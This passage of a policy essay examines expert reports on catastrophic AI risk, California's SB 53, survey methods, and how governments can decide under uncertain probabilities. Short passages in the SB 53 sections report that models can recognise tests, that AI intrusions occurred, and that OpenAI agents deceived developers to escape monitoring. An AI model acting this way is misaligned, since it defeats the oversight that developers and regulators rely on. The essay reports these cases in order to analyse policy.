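On whether to act, Bommasani and colleagues write that if the people with the most extreme warnings are right, "and we are uncertain if they will be", the cost of doing nothing now is extremely high. They cite a British review of climate economics, which put the long-run cost of inaction at 5% or more of world output a year and the cost of action at about 1%. They could not make the same comparison for AI without a probability. A precaution is worth its cost if

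$$p \times e \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the chance of the disaster, $L$ is the loss it would cause, $e$ is the share of that loss the precaution would prevent, and $C$ is what the precaution costs. Suppose a disaster would cost 5% of output. A measure that prevents it completely and costs 1% of output is worthwhile only if the disaster is more than 20% likely. A disclosure rule might prevent only a hundredth of the loss, but if it costs a thousandth of 1% of output, it is worthwhile at anything above 2%. Cheap measures can therefore appeal to people with very different estimates of the danger, and most of the report's recommendations are cheap ones. A legislator who thinks the risk is one in a million would still have reason to say no.

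### From draft to final version

The group published a draft in March 2025. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who have very different views of the danger. The group then invited public comments and received more than 60, with academics, businesses and civil society groups each sending at least a quarter. The final version summarises the comments without naming anyone, so readers can't tell whether companies or their critics prompted a particular change.

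The largest addition was new evidence of risk. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The additions also included evidence that models can often recognise tests, though the report calls the effects seen so far "currently benign". Much of this evidence came from the companies themselves, and the report recommends that outsiders verify their claims.

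The revised California Report on Frontier AI Policy also advised starting incident reporting with a narrow list of harms, so that many minor reports would not hide the serious ones. It strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on computing power and added a discussion of whether compulsory disclosure might violate the constitutional right to free speech.

### What Wiener took from the report

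Wiener had a new bill, SB 53, before the report was finished. The Senate's version covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, both of which had been in SB 1047. The California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53*, shows that amendments in the Assembly later added the sections on transparency and incident reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" for Wiener to add them in July.

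His own account supports this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed a statement from him in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. In it he said that the bill drew its recommendations from the report, and that the report had emphasised "the growing evidence" for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The report had called that evidence "unclear but growing", but his statement left out "unclear". The law then included the same three dangers in a legislative finding, which is quoted in a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

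| | Report, June 2025 | Law, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies disclose data sources, safety, security, testing and downstream use, and outsiders check their claims | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic risk assessments with each new model |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
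| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting contractors, and people who report dangers that break no law | Protects safety staff who report serious dangers, even if no law is broken, but not contractors |
| Thresholds | Don't rely on computing power alone, generally avoid company size, and keep the rules adaptable | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million; a state department recommends updates each year |

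The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The report contains no such figures. The Delphi panel's threshold was 1 million deaths, 20,000 times the law's figure of 50.

The report's influence is clearest on transparency. In July the committee added a requirement for companies to disclose the capability levels at which they consider a model dangerous, and justified it with passages from Google and OpenAI documents that the working group had collected. The committee also quoted the report's recommendation to combine mandatory and voluntary incident reporting, but SB 1047 had already required developers to report safety incidents. The 24-hour deadline for emergencies came from a comparison with New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill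 with a 72-hour limit.

Whistleblower protection was even older, though the report gave Wiener an argument for covering dangers that don't involve breaking the law. CalCompute did not come from the report, which treated public computing resources as outside its scope.

The committee quoted the report's criticism of relying on computing power alone, and in response limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had suggested. Yet the report advises against thresholds based on company size, because a small company can build a dangerous model. The committee wanted to spare start-ups, however, and the report does accept exemptions for small businesses where that is the aim.

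### What bargaining removed

By September, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill again, Wiener had narrowed it considerably "to address opposition concerns". He had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies would no longer have to publish their assessments of risks from using models internally, but they would have to send confidential summaries to the state. He had also broadened the bill in one respect, by lowering the number of casualties that counted as catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50.

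The most important provision removed was the requirement for annual independent audits from 2030. The committee had added it in July to carry out the report's advice on outside assessment, and acknowledged in September that the deleted provision had matched that advice. The law still requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an audit. It also lacks the legal protection for independent researchers that the report favoured. The report summarised its approach as "trust but verify", but the law does much more to make companies explain their practices than to verify those explanations.

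On 29 September, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar said, carefully and accurately, that SB 53 "moves us towards" the principles in their report (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it concentrated on the largest models, but SB 53, which he signed, does the same. His change of position probably owes more to SB 53's milder obligations than to new evidence about which models are dangerous.

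### Too weak or too strict

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology companies had successfully lobbied to weaken the law and that it had lost provisions on safety and liability. SB 1047 would have penalised developers whose models caused deaths or property damage. SB 53 penalises developers for failing to publish or report required information, making false statements, or breaking their own safety frameworks. The maximum fine amounts to at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that leading companies already followed. This could stop those companies from abandoning the practices under competitive pressure, but it also means that the law required little new from them.

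Business groups also cited the report in arguing that even the narrowed bill went too far. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations fairly quoted its warning about company size to argue that the bill ignored dangerous models from small developers. They were less fair when they quoted the report as warning against the level of disclosure the bill required. That passage only advises care with details of specific vulnerabilities. The summaries they objected to were confidential, and the report called oversight of internal testing critical.

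Bommasani and colleagues take no position on any particular bill. In response to the complaint that disclosure slows innovation, they argue that AI companies are so secretive that they could reveal much more with little or no downside. A 2024 index supports the claim that companies are secretive. Developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects. The index doesn't show that greater openness would have so little downside. Others fear that disclosure will become a substitute for real change. Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency alone can't repair harm or guarantee accountability, which looks more important now that the audits are gone.

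### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Newsom had presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. By October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* counted New York and Illinois among the states with laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for advanced AI. California's example doesn't fully explain these laws, since New York's legislature had passed its bill before Wiener added similar provisions to SB 53.

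The intrusions that summer exposed a gap in the reporting rules. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and Anthropic's four incidents don't appear to have hurt anyone. The July version of the bill also counted property damage, so it might have covered them. OpenAI's agents are a harder case, because the law does cover some models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy had recommended a narrow start, but it had also praised reporting systems in other industries for collecting near misses. An intrusion that injures nobody is a near miss that regulators would want to study. The state's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027.

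The main federal threat to SB 53 is a bipartisan draft House bill released in June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. It would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. If Congress passed it, California could lose the power to enforce much of SB 53, but a similar requirement would apply nationwide.

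Court rulings may also affect SB 53. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged a different California law, which makes developers disclose what data they train on. A district court refused to block that law, and in July the state asked an appeals court to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned that judges are more likely to accept compulsory disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. A description of training data fits that standard better than an assessment of catastrophic risk, on which experts disagree, so SB 53 could be harder to defend even if California wins this case.

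## What the cases have in common, and whether policy should use their numbers

This table compares nine of the main reports.

| | Question | Who answered | Selection | Threshold and horizon | Combining rule | Dissent | Who paid for or requested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | What does research show about AI's emerging risks? | Over 100 contributors | Chair appointed writers; governments nominated advisers | Loss of control that is extremely costly or impossible to reverse; no date | Chair has final say on text | Range of views described | UK government, for the Bletchley countries |
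| UN panel, 2026 | What does research show about opportunities and risks? | 40 members | Secretary-General proposed them; General Assembly voted | "Catastrophic", undefined; no date | "Broad consensus" | None printed | Germany, Japan, Spain, Omidyar Network Fund |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | How likely is extinction or similar? | 2,778 researchers | All authors at six venues invited; 15% replied | Extinction or similar disempowerment; no date, or 100 years | Median and mean | All answers published | Open Philanthropy and others |
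| Tournament, 2022 | How likely are catastrophe and extinction? | 169 experts and superforecasters | Applications and networks | Over 10% dead within five years, or under 5,000 survivors; 2030, 2050, 2100 | Median of each group | Separate medians and written reasons | Musk Foundation, Long-Term Future Fund |
| Study of opposing views, 2023 | What evidence would narrow the gap? | 22 forecasters and specialists | Picked for their views | Extinction or lasting collapse; 2100 | Median of each side | Both sides' forecasts and reasons | Open Philanthropy |
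| Delphi study, 2026 | How severe are 24 risks? | 272 specialists | Invitations, networks, self-nomination | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm; 2030 | Mean | Comments and public data | Commonwealth Bank of Australia |
| LEAP, ninth wave, 2026 | How likely is catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid? | Standing expert panel | Invitations, then weighting | Over 10% dead within five years; 2030, 2050, 2100 | Median | Opposing arguments summarised | Forecasting Research Institute |
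| Carlsmith, 2021 | How likely is catastrophe from power-seeking AI? | One author | Not applicable | Permanent disempowerment; 2070 | Six probabilities multiplied | 12 outside reviews | Open Philanthropy |
| California report, 2025 | How should the state govern advanced AI? | 23 authors | Three leaders chosen by the governor | None | Joint text | Comments summarised without names | Governor of California |

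The three documents that governments asked for give no probability of catastrophe. All the probabilities come from the other six projects. Open Philanthropy or the Forecasting Research Institute was involved in every one of those except the Delphi study, so policymakers who want a probability have few sources to choose from.

The tournament and LEAP use the same definition of catastrophe, but the same institute wrote both. Otherwise no two of the six projects share a threshold and a date, so one project's figure can't be used to confirm another's. Only AI Impacts started from a defined population and invited everyone in it.

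### The same people

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the people who wrote, advised on and reviewed it, and those who ran its secretariat. The published author list (Bengio and colleagues) adds the government nominees. At least 19 of these people also worked on one of the other reports.

| Other report | People who also worked on the Safety Report | Number |
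|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Bengio, Ludermir, Ravindran, Schölkopf | 4 |
| Delphi study | Barry, Bucknall, Casper, Murray, Mylius, Newman, Ng, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Paskov, Smith | 10 |
| California report | Bommasani, Cryst, Cuéllar, Singer | 4 |
| AI results of the 2022 tournament | Hadshar | 1 |

Aleksandra Korolova also sits on the UN panel and co-wrote the Delphi study. This count is based on matching names, so two people who share a name could have been counted as one.

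The overlap is modest, at a tenth of the UN panel and about a twentieth of the Delphi study's authors, but it looks larger given the roles involved. Bengio leads or co-leads two of the reports, and two of the Safety Report's three chapter leads co-wrote the Delphi study. The Forecasting Research Institute also supplied forecasts to the Safety Report.

The people involved in more than one case don't all think alike. The Safety Report's contributors include Narayanan, Kapoor and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey. A finding that satisfied both Dietterich and Geoffrey Hinton would deserve extra weight. But we can't assume that any particular sentence in the report satisfied both, because, according to its disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including the Chair.

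### Ten experts who count for two

Even people who have never worked together can make the same mistake if they have read the same papers and had the same training. Suppose each expert's error has two parts of equal typical size, a part that all ten experts share and a part that is the expert's own. Give each part a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared size of an error. One expert's total error then has a variance of 2. Averaging ten answers shrinks only the personal part, so the variance of the average is

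$$1+\frac{1}{10}=1.1$$

The average of $n$ fully independent experts would have a variance of $2/n$, which equals 1.1 when $n$ is about 1.8. The average of the ten experts is therefore less precise than the average of two independent ones. The same would be true of a thousand experts, because averaging doesn't remove the shared part of the variance. If the shared part were only a tenth of the variance, the average of ten experts would be about as precise as that of five independent ones.

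Nobody knows how large the shared error is in forecasts of extinction, since measuring it would require knowing the right answer. The tournament gives a hint for nearer-term questions, where experts and superforecasters both greatly underestimated progress in AI.

Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk. That is evidence against simple groupthink, but it doesn't rule out a shared error. The ten experts in the example would also disagree, because their personal errors differ, even though their shared error pushes all their estimates in the same direction.

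### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton object to governments using these probabilities, but not to academics or companies forecasting extinction. Their objection is partly about democracy, since a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's number doesn't provide one.

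Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar cases, as insurers do. Statisticians call these cases a reference class. Forecasters of AI risk have tried the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us judge whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

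Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory that has passed tests. Although no asteroid has wiped out a civilisation, scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

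That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. After months of debate in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Hinton, who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such estimates is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

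Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good record on ordinary questions can't tell us whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does too, but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. If their questions cover the whole range of probabilities, we would need around a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from their Brier scores which of them is better.

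This makes the problem look worse than it is, because the two forecasters give the same answer to 99% of those questions. A test made up of rare events would be much quicker. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events. If those forecasts are right, the chance that none of the events happens is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 4.9\%$$

If none of the events happened, we would have good reason to think the forecaster's 1% was too high. Tournament organisers could run such a test. But a forecaster could pass it on floods and plane crashes and still be badly wrong about AI, and we lack similar cases for testing forecasts about AI.

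Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One popular scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates.

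Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions. That is a defensible political principle, but a government that wants to know the size of the risk needs to look for errors in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor would also trust superforecasters over AI specialists if they had to choose, but the superforecasters were the group that most underestimated AI's progress.

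### Deciding without a reliable number

A government can't avoid making a judgement about probability by refusing to state one, since doing nothing is also a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

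They advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The same commenter replied that policies should also help if the risk is high. Sarma and colleagues take a similar approach. They compare AI to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is.

They also recommend that governments choose in advance which developments would make them change their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research. At the end of 2026, neither has clearly happened, though both are getting closer. A government can watch for these signs without a view on the probability of extinction.

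An invented example shows when the probability matters. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a government is considering three measures:

- An incident-reporting rule would cost $50 million and remove 1% of the risk.
- Better security for power and water systems would cost $1 billion, save $1.2 billion in ordinary cybercrime and remove 2% of the risk.
- A year's delay in releasing the most powerful models would cost $50 billion and remove 20% of the risk.

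The table gives the net benefit of each measure in billions of dollars, for three probabilities of catastrophe.

| Measure | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | +0.05 | +0.95 | +9.95 | 0.05% |
| Infrastructure security | +0.4 | +2.2 | +20.2 | Worthwhile even at zero |
| One-year delay | −48 | −30 | +150 | 2.5% |

People whose estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold could all support incident reporting and infrastructure security, though only infrastructure security meets Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of helping even if the risk is negligible. The decision on a delay, however, depends on the estimate. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and a change of that size would reverse the decision.

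The other inputs matter just as much. If the delay removed only 2% of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 25%. If it made AI more dangerous, as Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would, a higher probability of catastrophe would make the delay a worse idea. If we valued the loss at a thousand times as much, to allow for the people who might never be born, the delay would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.0025%. With a large enough loss, almost any measure that reduces the risk passes the test. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward is reason enough to believe in God.

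Their argument is therefore strongest against expensive restrictions justified mainly by a disputed probability, and gives governments little reason to reject cheap precautions.

### What policy audiences believe

Two surveys in 2026 questioned people closer to government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 111 American national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, sent 350 invitations through professional networks and offered $150 for a completed survey. The Future of Life Institute supported the project. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, so it is not a neutral funder. Two of the survey's four authors work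 at the Forecasting Research Institute, and Tkeshelashvili also co-wrote the Delphi study.

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. They were much less worried about mass death. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Either they expected most losses of control to be survivable, or they took "loss of control" to mean something fairly mild.

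The survey's most striking claim, made in a foreword by the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, is that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally find acceptable. But that majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions. That is about 34 people, or 31% of everyone surveyed. Only 45% of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and the rest of the 61% chose the same range for both answers. Of all those asked how much risk society should accept, 24% said they were too uncertain to give a number.

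The respondents agreed much more about rules. Almost all (96%) said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% opposed letting AI start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that deciding which actions are off limits may be more urgent than deciding how much risk to accept. This fits the worked example, since people can support a rule without agreeing on a probability.

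The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed its members and people at partner institutions abroad. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, though 119 people answered only the first two sections. Among those who gave their details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were at least 65 years old. According to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the project.

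The published results include no probability of extinction. They mainly concern who will control AI in 2035, and the respondents were pessimistic about governments. More than 80% expected the rules for AI to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. Respondents split 46% to 54% on whether a few actors or dozens would be able to build the most advanced systems.

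More than 70% of respondents thought that a serious AI accident would lead to more coherent governance, and a similar majority said the same of a binding treaty. Brandt and Segal's summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, describes an accident as what respondents consider "the most likely trigger for change". The full results don't establish that, because they show only what respondents think each event would do if it happened.

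Recent events seem to have changed some minds. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili said that many respondents had updated their predictions in the last few months. She was sure that the AI intrusions disclosed after the survey closed would have affected the results. But these people were reacting to progress in AI, so their changes of mind are little evidence of whether expert reports persuade anyone.

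One study did measure opinions before and after people heard the case for AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

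The speaker co-wrote the study, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and people answered again immediately after hearing him. So the result shows that an advocate can change newcomers' views, at least briefly. It is much weaker evidence of how an official would respond to a 200-page report.

The California case is better evidence that a report can affect policy, because legislators quoted the working group's advice when they amended SB 53. But they may have used the report to support changes they already wanted.

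### Tests for a reader

Anyone can apply these tests to a report on AI risk, usually within an hour.

1. Write the headline figure out as a full sentence, with the event, the date and any assumptions about how people will respond. If the report doesn't supply all of these, don't compare its figure with anyone else's.
2. Look for the mildest event that would count. If a financial loss with no deaths qualifies, the figure isn't a probability of mass death.
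3. Check how many people answered that particular question. A survey of 111 people can have a headline that rests on 56.
4. Look for the spread as well as the average. A median of 33% means one thing if most answers are near a third, and another if half of them are below 15% or above 75%.
5. Find out who received an invitation and how many declined. Then work out what the result would be if everyone who declined had given a very low answer, and again if they had given a very high one.
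6. Compare the authors, funders and main sources with those of the last report you read. If they largely match, treat the two reports as one and a bit.
7. Follow the footnotes for the most alarming sentence and the most reassuring one. Check that the sources support them and are recent enough to describe today's AI.
8. See what a contributor who disagreed could do about it, and whether the report prints any objections. On funding, look for amounts and conditions as well as names, because, as Tucker and colleagues put it, "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence".
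9. If someone uses the report to support a policy, estimate the probability at which that policy would break even. If every credible estimate is on the same side of it, there is no need to settle the number. If the estimates fall on both sides, the report can't make the decision, and its supporters need to explain why they believe one end of the range.
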